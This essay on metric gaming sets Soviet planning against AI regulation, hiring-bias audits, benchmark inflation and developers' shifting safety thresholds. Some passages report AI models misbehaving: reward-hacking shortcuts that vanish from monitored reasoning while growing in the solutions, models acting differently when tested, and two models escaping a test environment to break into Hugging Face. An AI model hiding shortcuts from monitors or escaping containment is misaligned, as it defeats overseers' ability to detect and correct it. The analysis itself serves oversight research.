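In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

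The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if the software's output decides the matter alone, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Each employer judges for itself whether its software meets that test. If two employers use the same product but their recruiters give its scores different weight, the law may cover only one of them. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such software, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

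A Soviet director could not declare his factory outside the plan. If a regulated party can decide whether a rule applies to it, its easiest response to a bad score may be not to publish one. The prediction from planned economies needs to be corrected for this difference.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Before the students began their search, one employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so only because it had stopped using the software in New York.

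An employer with a bad audit result could save money by not publishing it. The highest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Suppose 100 employers have audits and half of them have a ratio below 0.8. If every employer with a good result publishes it, but only one in ten of those with a bad result does, the public will see 55 audits, five of them with a ratio below 0.8. Hiring software will seem to fail about 9 per cent of audits when it really fails 50 per cent, even though every published figure is correct.

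### How much a simple ratio can move

Auditors also make choices in calculating the ratio that can matter as much as the software does. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the law lets an audit omit some periods of past data if it discloses the omission. The law also largely lets auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. The invented examples below show the effect of four features that Gerchick and colleagues found in published audits.

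| Feature of the audit | Example | Effect on the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | The software selects 50 per cent of a small group, 45 per cent of white applicants and 38 per cent of Black applicants | 0.76 for Black applicants against the small group, 0.84 against white applicants |
| Pooled data | An employer's own ratio is 0.6, but it supplies only a tenth of the data, and the other employers' ratio is 0.9 | 0.87 in the published audit |
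| Median score | Equal shares of men and women score above the median, but the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, 15 of them men | 1.0 in the audit, 0.33 among those interviewed |
| Missing data | 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go forward, and the audit leaves out 20 people whose sex is unknown | 0.8 in the audit, but anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0 if all 20 were women |

Pooling is lawful, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The law says to compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1. But 54 per cent of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected included a ratio above 1, so auditors were evidently reading the rule in different ways.

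Missing data was the most common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question. On that deliberately extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assigned the unknown applicants to groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

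The law allows "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and 16 per cent of the audit reports relied on it. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so with enough fake applicants every ratio will come out close to 1, however the software scores real people. Of everything in the audits, this most resembles Soviet paper output. But the reports disclose the random scores, and an auditor with no real data may have seen no other way to produce the report that the law requires.

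There is less evidence about whether requiring a score leads people to neglect what it leaves out. Nearly every audit covered only the required ratios, which are for sex, race and ethnicity, although hiring software might also disadvantage older or disabled applicants. But to show that the law made anything worse, researchers would have to find that software vendors had improved those ratios by making outcomes worse for other groups.

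### What the city's inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller later examined how well the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises them. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied on complaints to find other violations, but 75 per cent of the state auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department.

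The city's officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so they probably missed the problems more from lack of expertise and effort than from a wish to protect employers. Whatever the reason, a company that posted a poor audit had little to fear, and one that posted nothing had even less. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

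### Choosing the best of many scores

No law requires AI developers to do well on the best-known tests of general ability, but attention from customers, investors and journalists has been enough to distort the scores.

One of the most prominent rankings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period it covers.

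This raises scores even when all the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some versions will score too high by chance. If chance typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, the best of ten identical versions will on average score about 15 points too high. In simulations reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points implies that users prefer a model's answers about 64 per cent of the time. Part of such a gain can be genuine, because the company may be picking a better version. But the paper also reports tests on the real Arena, which found that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting identical models.

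A developer that would rather not find an ability can report a single attempt. A regulator reading any score, high or low, would therefore want to know how many attempts the developer made and how many versions it tested.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. It has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. For each one, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier version and discard the faulty ones.

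Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many problems were still faulty. Engineers examined 138 that OpenAI's o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and judged that 59.4 per cent had serious flaws. For instance, one problem's hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail.

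The other reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of the total score, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

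OpenAI does not accuse anyone of cheating. The problems and their solutions were public, and developers train on public code. A score can therefore lose its meaning without any gaming, although a developer that benefits from contamination has little reason to look for it. OpenAI's statement is fairly credible because it discredits a test that OpenAI made and that its own models did well on. Epoch AI also describes the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

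OpenAI had also used the same score to assess risk. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of how the company judged whether a model had reached "medium" risk for acting autonomously. A high score was therefore good for marketing but could count towards a higher risk rating. Contamination would have made models look more dangerous than they were, while the faulty tests would have made them look safer. When a company's prestige and its safety duties depend on the same test, its wish to look good should at least discourage it from hiding the ability the test measures.

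Complaints that a model does worse in use than in tests are common but hard to assess. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) covered one such dispute in October 2026, the day after Google announced the model with impressive scores. Early users could have been judging it on tasks outside the benchmarks' stated scope.

### Punishing the warning sign

Some tests look for misbehaviour instead of ability, and developers would like to report that they found little. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions such a plan.

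To estimate the effect of training on the written reasoning itself, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any product. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61 per cent |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26 per cent |
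| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. If shortcuts increased in step with their signs, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent, there were 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure probably caused the silence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning.

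Employers who withhold bad hiring audits produce the same pattern. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 exposes the employer to a lawsuit, so low ratios go unpublished whether or not the software improves. In both cases, the pressure applies to the indicator, which is easier to remove than the underlying problem.

The comparison with companies has limits, though. Training gradually adjusts a model toward whatever earns more reward, so the model needn't have intended to hide anything. A company has to decide to conceal, and usually needs employees who could report it to stay quiet. It may also fear that a regulator will discover the truth some other way, and then a penalty can discourage the conduct as well as the admission. The result also comes from one small run, which Google could study only because it could also spot shortcuts in the solutions themselves. A regulator that has only the company's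 own report would see only the first row of the table.

### Do AI systems adapt to tests faster than people?

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that AI makes the old problem of Goodhart's law worse. When Volkswagen cheated on diesel-emissions tests, its engineers had to understand the test, write software that recognised it and install that software in cars. People also overlook obvious ways to improve a score. But the process of training an AI model finds whatever raises the reward, without anyone having to work out the trick.

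Google's training run gives them some support, because the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned more than tripled during training. So does the contrast with the experiment on Chinese managers and students. Many of the participants had still not learned to hide their productivity after two dozen games, while a model can make far more attempts than that in training.

But taking a test does not normally change a model's parameters, so the claim that nothing stands between the test and the model's adaptation is too strong. For the model to adapt, somebody has to include the test, or something resembling it, in later training. The answers to SWE-bench Verified got into models because people had published them and other people had collected the text. A private test is much harder to adapt to in this way, although a model might still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

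Gasser and his co-authors accept that measurement remains useful. They want regulators to check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it should, and to give every major evaluation framework an expiry date. Both proposals seem sensible given the dates in this section. SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months, and New York took about as long to start enforcing Local Law 144 after enacting it. A city that had written the benchmark into law in August 2024 might have begun enforcement just as OpenAI was abandoning it.

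They also recommend using several measures that constrain one another. Soviet planners tried something similar, but directors met whichever target mattered most for their bonus. Several measures should work better if no single one decides the outcome, but a law with penalties usually has to specify which result triggers them.

The hiring audits are some evidence against the more pessimistic versions of this argument. Despite the freedom employers had, 53 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that nine of 386 ratios were low. Their 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3 per cent of ratios are low and these occur at random, about half of such reports will include at least one.

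Some of those low ratios are probably chance results for small groups. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a selection rate less than four-fifths that of a white group, and the rest showed no clear pattern. But employers would hardly have published these figures without the law, and the state's auditors could not have found their 17 problems without audits to read. Nobody knows whether discrimination fell, because nobody can say how the employers that published nothing compare with those that did.

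A vendor that adjusts its software until the impact ratio for real applicants passes 0.8 has made the software select more people from the disadvantaged group, which is at least part of what the city wanted. By contrast, training on a benchmark's answers raises a developer's score without improving its model. Required scores should therefore hold up better when they measure what happens to people than when they measure performance on a fixed set of questions.

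Europe's postponed rules for high-risk systems will be a chance to check this. If the technical standards rely on public tests, scores on those tests should rise faster than scores on private tests of the same abilities. If companies may decide for themselves whether the rules cover a system, many will probably decide that the rules do not, and the authorities will struggle to tell which companies are right.

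## How planners and regulators game their own numbers

Soviet overseers often had reasons to prefer a flattering number to an accurate one. Ministries and provincial leaders were judged by the same ratio of actual to planned output as the factories below them, so an official who exposed a failing factory also exposed his own failure.

### Overseers with the same target

Harrison quotes a Soviet statistical official, interviewed in 1989, who complained that the authorities mainly pursued "petty targets" and went easier on more important ones. The case files support his complaint. Party investigators often found that senior officials had known about a fraud, but prosecutors rarely put them on trial with the managers.

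Living near Moscow also seems to have helped people avoid trial. The fifth of the population closest to the capital accounted for more than half of the party's investigations but less than a tenth of the trials in Harrison's sample. The most distant fifth accounted for a third of the trials and only a handful of investigations. Harrison suggests that people near the capital had better connections or more political value. However, the trials come from a single campaign and the investigations from two decades, so the two may not be directly comparable.

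Superiors also had other reasons for leniency. Managers who needed scarce materials often had to bribe suppliers or buy on illegal markets. Harrison and Markevich point out in *Hierarchies and Markets* that a superior who noticed this could not easily tell whether the manager was trying to fulfil the plan or subvert it. A superior who punished too quickly might lose a loyal manager. Some superiors even preferred subordinates with something to hide, because they were easier to control.

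The agencies responsible for catching false reports also reported figures on their own work. In June 1947 the Russian justice minister asked to stop sending Moscow monthly reports on prosecutions under the 1946 decree against *pripiski* (false reporting). He explained that new cases were now few and that none involved an offence committed since the decree. The number of trials probably depended more on how hard prosecutors were looking than on how common false reporting was, since the party's files contain another wave of frauds that peaked in 1952 and a larger one in 1960.

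### Changing the plan to fit the result

An overseer who does not want to accept a false report can change the target instead. Suppose a ministry has three plants, each with a target of 1,000 tonnes. Just before the year ends, it moves 100 tonnes of plant C's target to plant A.

| Plant | Output | Original target | Fulfilment | Revised target | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,100 | 1,000 | 110 per cent | 1,100 | 100 per cent |
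| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 per cent | 1,000 | 100 per cent |
| C | 900 | 1,000 | 90 per cent | 900 | 100 per cent |

The total has not changed, so the ministry can defend this as sensible management. But C's director now earns a bonus after missing the original plan, while A's director loses the reward for beating it. If plant C had produced only 700 tonnes, moving targets between plants would not have been enough, because the ministry as a whole would have been 200 tonnes short. It would have had to persuade the planners to lower its own target, or let somebody report 200 tonnes that were never produced.

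The East German data in *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* show that planners adjusted targets after the fact, partly in response to performance. Economists have discussed these adjustments mainly as evidence about the ratchet effect, but they also mean that a factory at 100 per cent of its plan may have met the original target or only the last revision.

Officials could have several motives for such a revision, including protecting their own record. In one clear case, Chelyabinsk's city executive illegally cut its 1959 construction plan and then shared out a million-ruble bonus, so the people who changed the number also collected the money.

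Another motive for changing a target was to correct a plan that nobody could fulfil. Planned supplies often failed to arrive, so a target that was reasonable in January could be impossible by June, and a planner who refused to change it would be punishing directors for other people's failures. If this was the motive, the change should have come soon after the problem became known and applied to every plant that shared it, not just those whose directors had powerful friends.

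Officials also wanted to avoid admitting mistakes. Khrushchev had publicly endorsed Ryazan's promise to triple its meat deliveries, and the promise's collapse damaged him. Leonid Brezhnev called the affair "a shameful business" in notes for the speech that led to Khrushchev's dismissal in 1964. This motive can discourage officials from openly lowering a target, since that would mean admitting the target was a mistake. They can more safely keep the number and change what counts toward it, as Ukraine's government did when it accepted storage certificates in place of potatoes.

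According to Harrison and Markevich, planners did not want to decide in detail which weapons the army should get, because they expected to take the blame for the inevitable mistakes. The army and the factories had to bargain over the details themselves.

### When a false report does less harm

Superiors who tolerated false reports sometimes did less damage than those who insisted on meeting the plan. Harrison recounts that part of the early increase in deliveries during the meat campaign was real and came from slaughtering livestock, including horses, on a massive scale.

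Suppose a farm has 100 cattle that produce 20 calves a year, so it can sell 20 animals a year indefinitely. The province orders it to sell 60. If the farm obeys, it ends the year with 60 cattle and can then sell only about 12 a year. If it sells 20 and reports 60, it still has 100 cattle and can produce as much as before. The false report may cost the farm money, as it did in Ovruch, where farms lost 360 rubles on each tonne of potatoes they pretended to sell.

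This defence of lying works only if nobody acts on the lie. China's leaders acted on the false harvest reports of 1958, which probably delayed famine relief. Even a harmless lie leaves the planner believing that the target was achievable, so the next target is likely to be just as unrealistic. A superior who knows the truth and openly lowers the target avoids both problems, but has to explain why the target was wrong.

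### What this predicts for AI agencies

Nobody judges an AI regulator by how many models companies produce, so it has less reason than a Soviet ministry to cover for the companies it oversees. But governments can give regulators and companies a common goal in other ways. *AI View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the British government has asked regulators to plan how they will promote responsible AI deployment and to report on their progress every year. The European Commission enforces the AI Act but is also under pressure to make Europe more competitive.

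If AI agencies behave like Soviet overseers, we should expect three things:

- **Higher thresholds:** an agency will raise a threshold when more models cross it than the agency can supervise, because a shorter list makes its coverage look better.
- **Unused discretion:** an agency will rarely designate a model below the threshold, because it can blame the law for an automatic result but has to defend its own decision.
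- **Counts of activity:** an agency will report documents received, tests run and meetings held, because these are easier to show than accidents prevented.

### Europe's unchanged threshold

The Commission has had an obvious reason to raise its 10^25 FLOP threshold. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. A year earlier, Epoch AI had already listed 33 models above the threshold, roughly one for each employee, and the list was growing.

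In spring 2025 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that many models probably exceeded the threshold and that the threshold should change over time. But he also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, which quotes him, suggested that raising it would fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

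The Commission then planned to brief EU countries in September 2025 on updating the threshold, according to MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. An internal document from early 2026 tentatively scheduled a possible revision for that year. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to one. At the start of December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25.

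The threshold has so far not risen as predicted. One reason may be that a failure by the AI Office would be less visible than a Soviet ministry's, which weakens the comparison. A ministry's failure appeared in its monthly fulfilment figures, but nobody publishes the share of systemic-risk models that the AI Office has examined, so an office with too many models can quietly concentrate on a few. The Commission also risks criticism from people worried about safety if it raises the threshold and from companies if it lowers it.

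Reluctance to admit error is a less convincing explanation, because the Commission's spokesman had said the threshold should change. Ordinary delay may be a sufficient explanation. A sudden increase just after somebody published how few models the office had examined would be a clearer sign of self-protection.

### The power to designate models

The Commission is not publicly known to have designated any model below the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the same internal document listed further criteria for designating models as a low priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cautions that this may not rule out their adoption in 2026.

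This fits the prediction, but the Commission may have had little need for the power, because the leading American companies' flagship models are already above 10^25 FLOP. Its inaction would be harder to explain if a distilled model with much less counted compute clearly matched them and the scientific panel had issued an alert about it. The Act lists factors for the Commission to consider, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users. But without more detail on how the Commission will weigh them, a provider near the threshold may struggle to predict a designation, which could make the power a weaker deterrent to shrinking a model.

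### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler reports that the office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

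This is a reasonable start, but nearly all of it is activity that an agency can count. The law may push the office further toward such activity. A provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Missing documents are also easier to prove than weak tests, so an office that wants quick results has reason to pursue documents first.

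On 11 September Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a possible recall in connection with specific incidents. But the AI Office had sent its first requests only 18 days earlier, and a month later some of its procedural rules were still in draft, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. The office had its legal powers, as "fully enforced" implied, but had hardly had time to use them.

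The incident behind the journalists' questions shows what such claims can leave out. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Another member of parliament, Axel Voss, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

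The AI Office may not have had a clear case. The *New York Times*, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found the legal position unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. An agency worried about its record would prefer the narrow reading because it avoids cases the agency could lose. But a careful lawyer might prefer it too, so the office's reading of one doubtful case is weak evidence of its motives.

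Four months is too short a time to judge the office by its fines, so its first report on its own work will be a better test. If the office reports how many serious problems it found and how many of those the providers had missed, it will be measuring something close to its purpose. Counting only reviews would have made New York City's inspectors look diligent, even though they missed most of the potential problems that state auditors later found in the same hiring audits.

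The British government already publishes something close to a plan-fulfilment ratio. In January 2026 it announced that it had delivered around 75 per cent of the commitments in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The figure may well be accurate, but it gives small commitments the same weight as large ones, so a department that wants a higher percentage has reason to finish the easy ones first.

### Moving a deadline before anyone misses it

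The closest European parallel to a late plan revision is a change to the AI Act's deadlines. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. On 8 July, less than four weeks before they were due to apply, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them by more than a year.

The EU had a good case for correcting an unworkable plan, because companies could not follow technical standards that did not exist. But its own institutions had helped make the plan unworkable. In February the Commission missed a legal deadline to publish guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Simmons & Simmons expected that delay to make a postponement of the rules more likely. An overseer that falls behind can unintentionally create the best argument for relaxing a rule.

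Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that legislators only gave themselves more time without fixing this. Postponing a rule lets everyone avoid admitting that it may have been badly designed. Still, legislators made the change openly and by a vote, whereas Chelyabinsk's officials cut their plan illegally and rewarded themselves for fulfilling it.

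### Companies that revise their own thresholds

A company that writes its own capability triggers sets the target, as a planner does, and is also held to it, as a factory is. If one of its models approaches a threshold, the company can move the threshold.

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. The current policy has only one threshold, which a model would cross if it could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of progress. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the older policy and wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold it then used had become uncomfortably subjective.

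This looks like a planner lowering a target that a factory is about to miss, except that Anthropic did not simply remove the duties attached to the lower threshold. That threshold required Anthropic to make a case that models with the wrong goals would not cause serious harm, and a separate threshold for sabotage now addresses similar risks.

The February revision also ended Anthropic's promise to hold back its models until it had adequate safeguards, even if no other developer did the same. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also wrote that testing was too immature to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

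The timing of an earlier change is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, dropping the requirement to protect them from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the company for weakening the standard at the last minute. Protecting a model from trusted employees is much harder than protecting it from outsiders, so the original requirement may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic had been able to work this out since 2023, and it changed the requirement only shortly before it would have had to meet it.

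When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as one of the framework's main risks and said it would address it through other policies, such as limits on political use. It also gave itself the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

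These conditions are stricter than anything a Soviet ministry had to meet, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If every company adopted such a clause, the ratchet could run in reverse, with one company's careless release leading the others to lower their standards in turn.

Both companies' main explanation is that competition keeps any developer from being much more careful than the others. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive called in September for third-party evaluators and an antitrust exemption that would let companies coordinate on safety. His call is consistent with the reason the company gave in February, but a company that wanted to blame its competitors for a weaker policy would say the same thing. If developers get the exemption and Anthropic then restores its promise to hold back unsafe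 models, the explanation will look sincere.

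## Reward rules, fixed targets and competition as limits on gaming

Soviet officials knew that directors understated what their plants could do. In 1971 the government introduced a bonus rule that let an enterprise raise its own target and earn more for doing so. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) showed mathematically why such a rule could reward directors for reporting their plants' capacity honestly.

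Planners might have avoided the problem by abolishing targets and paying a fixed rate for each unit produced. Weitzman objected that, besides high output, planners needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would produce. Too few motors can stop a tractor factory, while unexpected extra motors are nearly worthless.

### Paying for an honest forecast

The rule had three stages:

1. Planners gave the enterprise a provisional target, a bonus for meeting it, and three rates called α, β and γ.
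2. The enterprise proposed its own target. Its planned bonus rose by β for each unit it added to the provisional target and fell by β for each unit it took off.
3. After production, planners added α for each unit above the proposed target, or subtracted γ for each unit below it.

Directors earn the most by making honest promises if α is less than β and β is less than γ. An extra unit then earns a director more if it was promised than if it wasn't, and failing to deliver a promised unit loses more than promising it earned. Soviet instructions required α to be at least 30 per cent below β, and γ at least 30 per cent above β.

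Suppose the provisional target is 100 units, the bonus for meeting it is 100, and the plant can produce 110. The rates are α = 0.2, β = 0.4 and γ = 0.8.

| Proposed target | Planned bonus | Adjustment after producing 110 | Final bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | +2 | 102 |
| 110 | 104 | 0 | 104 |
| 120 | 108 | −8 | 100 |

A director who is unsure what the plant can produce does best by proposing a target that has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of being met, which is two thirds here. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 95 and 125, the director should propose 105. A director who dislikes risk would propose a lower target.

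Planners could adjust the rates to suit the product. Weitzman recommended setting γ according to the damage that an unexpected shortfall would do, so it should be high for raw materials that many other factories need. He found no evidence that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the rates.

A director who promised 110 units and produced 109 would lose only 0.8 under this rule, whereas missing the target by 1 per cent under the older system could cost the whole bonus. The new rule should therefore have reduced the temptation to report a last unit that had not been produced.

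### When proposals fed the next plan

The rule's weakness is that the provisional target still affects what directors earn. If it had been 90 in the example, the honest director would have earned 108 instead of 104. Directors therefore gained if planners underestimated what their plants could produce, and an honest proposal corrected the planners' mistake.

Suppose planners use each proposal as the next provisional target and keep the basic bonus at 100. A director who always proposes 100 and produces 110 earns 102 every year. A director who proposes 110 and produces it earns 104 until the planners raise the provisional target, and 100 from then on. If they raise it after a year, the honest director earns 2 more than the other in the first year and 2 less in every later year.

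The 1971 rule was supposed to avoid this by fixing the numbers for a whole five-year plan. Weitzman expected the delay to make the ratchet effect much weaker but not to eliminate it. In the example, the director would gain from honesty for five years before losing by it, but would gain overall only if they discounted the future at more than about 15 per cent a year. This assumes that planners ignore the plant's actual output. If planners considered it, the director would also have to produce less to keep the secret, and so would gain from hiding only if they valued the saved effort.

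*The Socialist Economic System*, a set of university lecture slides, attributes the rule's failure to planners raising the next target. The slides add that a similar scheme worked at IBM because managers in a market economy can work for other employers. The slides give no data for either claim.

Kushnirsky (1982), in *Soviet Planning*, describes other problems with the bonus system. He worked at a research institute under Gosplan, the state planning committee, before emigrating. In his account, bonuses depended on several indicators, including output growth, profitability, labour productivity and the share of high-quality goods, so a director could make up for failure on one with success on another. Managers could also draw on about 30 special bonus funds to compensate for penalties. Bonus rates varied between enterprises in the same industry and changed substantially over time. A director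 therefore could not count on an honest proposal earning the most, even without a ratchet.

### A forecast from an AI developer

Weitzman thought the rule could be useful outside planned economies, for instance to make a contractor give the American government an honest cost estimate for an experimental nuclear reactor. An AI regulator could try a reversed version, in which a developer declares how capable a model is in some dangerous field.

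Suppose safeguards cost the developer 0.4 for each point of capability it declares. If tests later show that the model is more capable than declared, the developer pays 0.8 for each undeclared point. If the model is less capable than declared, the developer gets back 0.2 for each excess point. For a model with a true score of 110, declaring 110 costs 44, declaring 100 costs 48 and declaring 120 costs 46, so the developer pays least by declaring the true score.

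But a model's dangerous ability may never be discovered, whereas a reactor's final cost eventually becomes known. Hiding a point saves the developer 0.4 in safeguards and brings a penalty of 0.8 only if somebody discovers it, so the developer does better by reporting honestly only if the chance of discovery is above one half. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 4 per point, ten times the cost of the safeguards.

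Because test scores depend on the set-up, a developer could also declare an honest score and still face a penalty if someone else later found better instructions for the model. No AI regulator appears to have tried such a rule.

### Promises that lasted five years

One Soviet experiment suggests that fixed terms could persuade an enterprise to reveal surplus workers it had been hiding. In 1967 the authorities fixed the total wage bill of the Shchekino chemical plant and let it raise pay if it met its plan with fewer people. Within two years the plant had shed 853 workers, which Kushnirsky roughly estimates at a tenth of its workforce. Before the experiment, the plant had little reason to admit that it could manage without them.

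The Communist Party's Central Committee allowed several other plants to do the same, but the experiment lasted only until the early 1970s. The original plant had responded as hoped, but the authorities gave up because extending the promise would have been too expensive. They could find new jobs for workers from a few plants, but not for a tenth of the workers at every plant in the country.

Five-year production targets were even harder to keep. Until 1971 the five-year plans set targets only for their final year. The next two plans had targets for every year, and from 1973 the size of an enterprise's bonus fund depended partly on how its annual target compared with the five-year plan's figure for that year. But planners still allocated materials one year at a time, so a factory could have a fixed target for 1975 without any assurance that it would get the steel to meet it. Kushnirsky writes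 that the yearly figures in the five-year plans were higher than those in the annual plans, and that by the third year they were "practically useless".

Ministries changed even the annual targets. At the end of November 1979, 6,600 of the country's 43,000 enterprises and production associations were behind plan, but by the end of December only 2,800 were. A Soviet article that Kushnirsky cites attributes the improvement to ministries cutting targets that month. Some enterprises probably caught up in a last-minute rush, but the number behind plan also fell by more than half in December 1977 and December 1978.

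Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, explains why changing the rules for enterprises was unlikely to succeed on its own. The government still judged ministries by quantity, and ministries had considerable power over their enterprises. A ministry short of output had a reason to override the terms an enterprise had been promised. In 1979 the government decreed that annual targets must not be lower than the five-year ones, but Hewett calls the decree "virtually stillborn". New reforms came every five or six years, so a sensible director would have doubted that any terms would last.

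### Announcing AI thresholds in advance

An AI regulator could publish its future thresholds years ahead, so that no developer's results would affect them. This would bring little benefit for compute thresholds, where the ratchet effect is already weak, and it would require the regulator to forecast technical progress. Suppose the European Commission scheduled its threshold to rise 4.6-fold a year, the growth rate that Epoch AI assumed for the largest training runs. If actual growth slowed to twofold, even runs that started at a hundred times the threshold would fall below it in the sixth year.

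Developers could also game the dates on which a threshold rises. If the threshold rose tenfold every January, a company planning a large training run in November would have a reason to wait. Small monthly increases would mostly avoid this.

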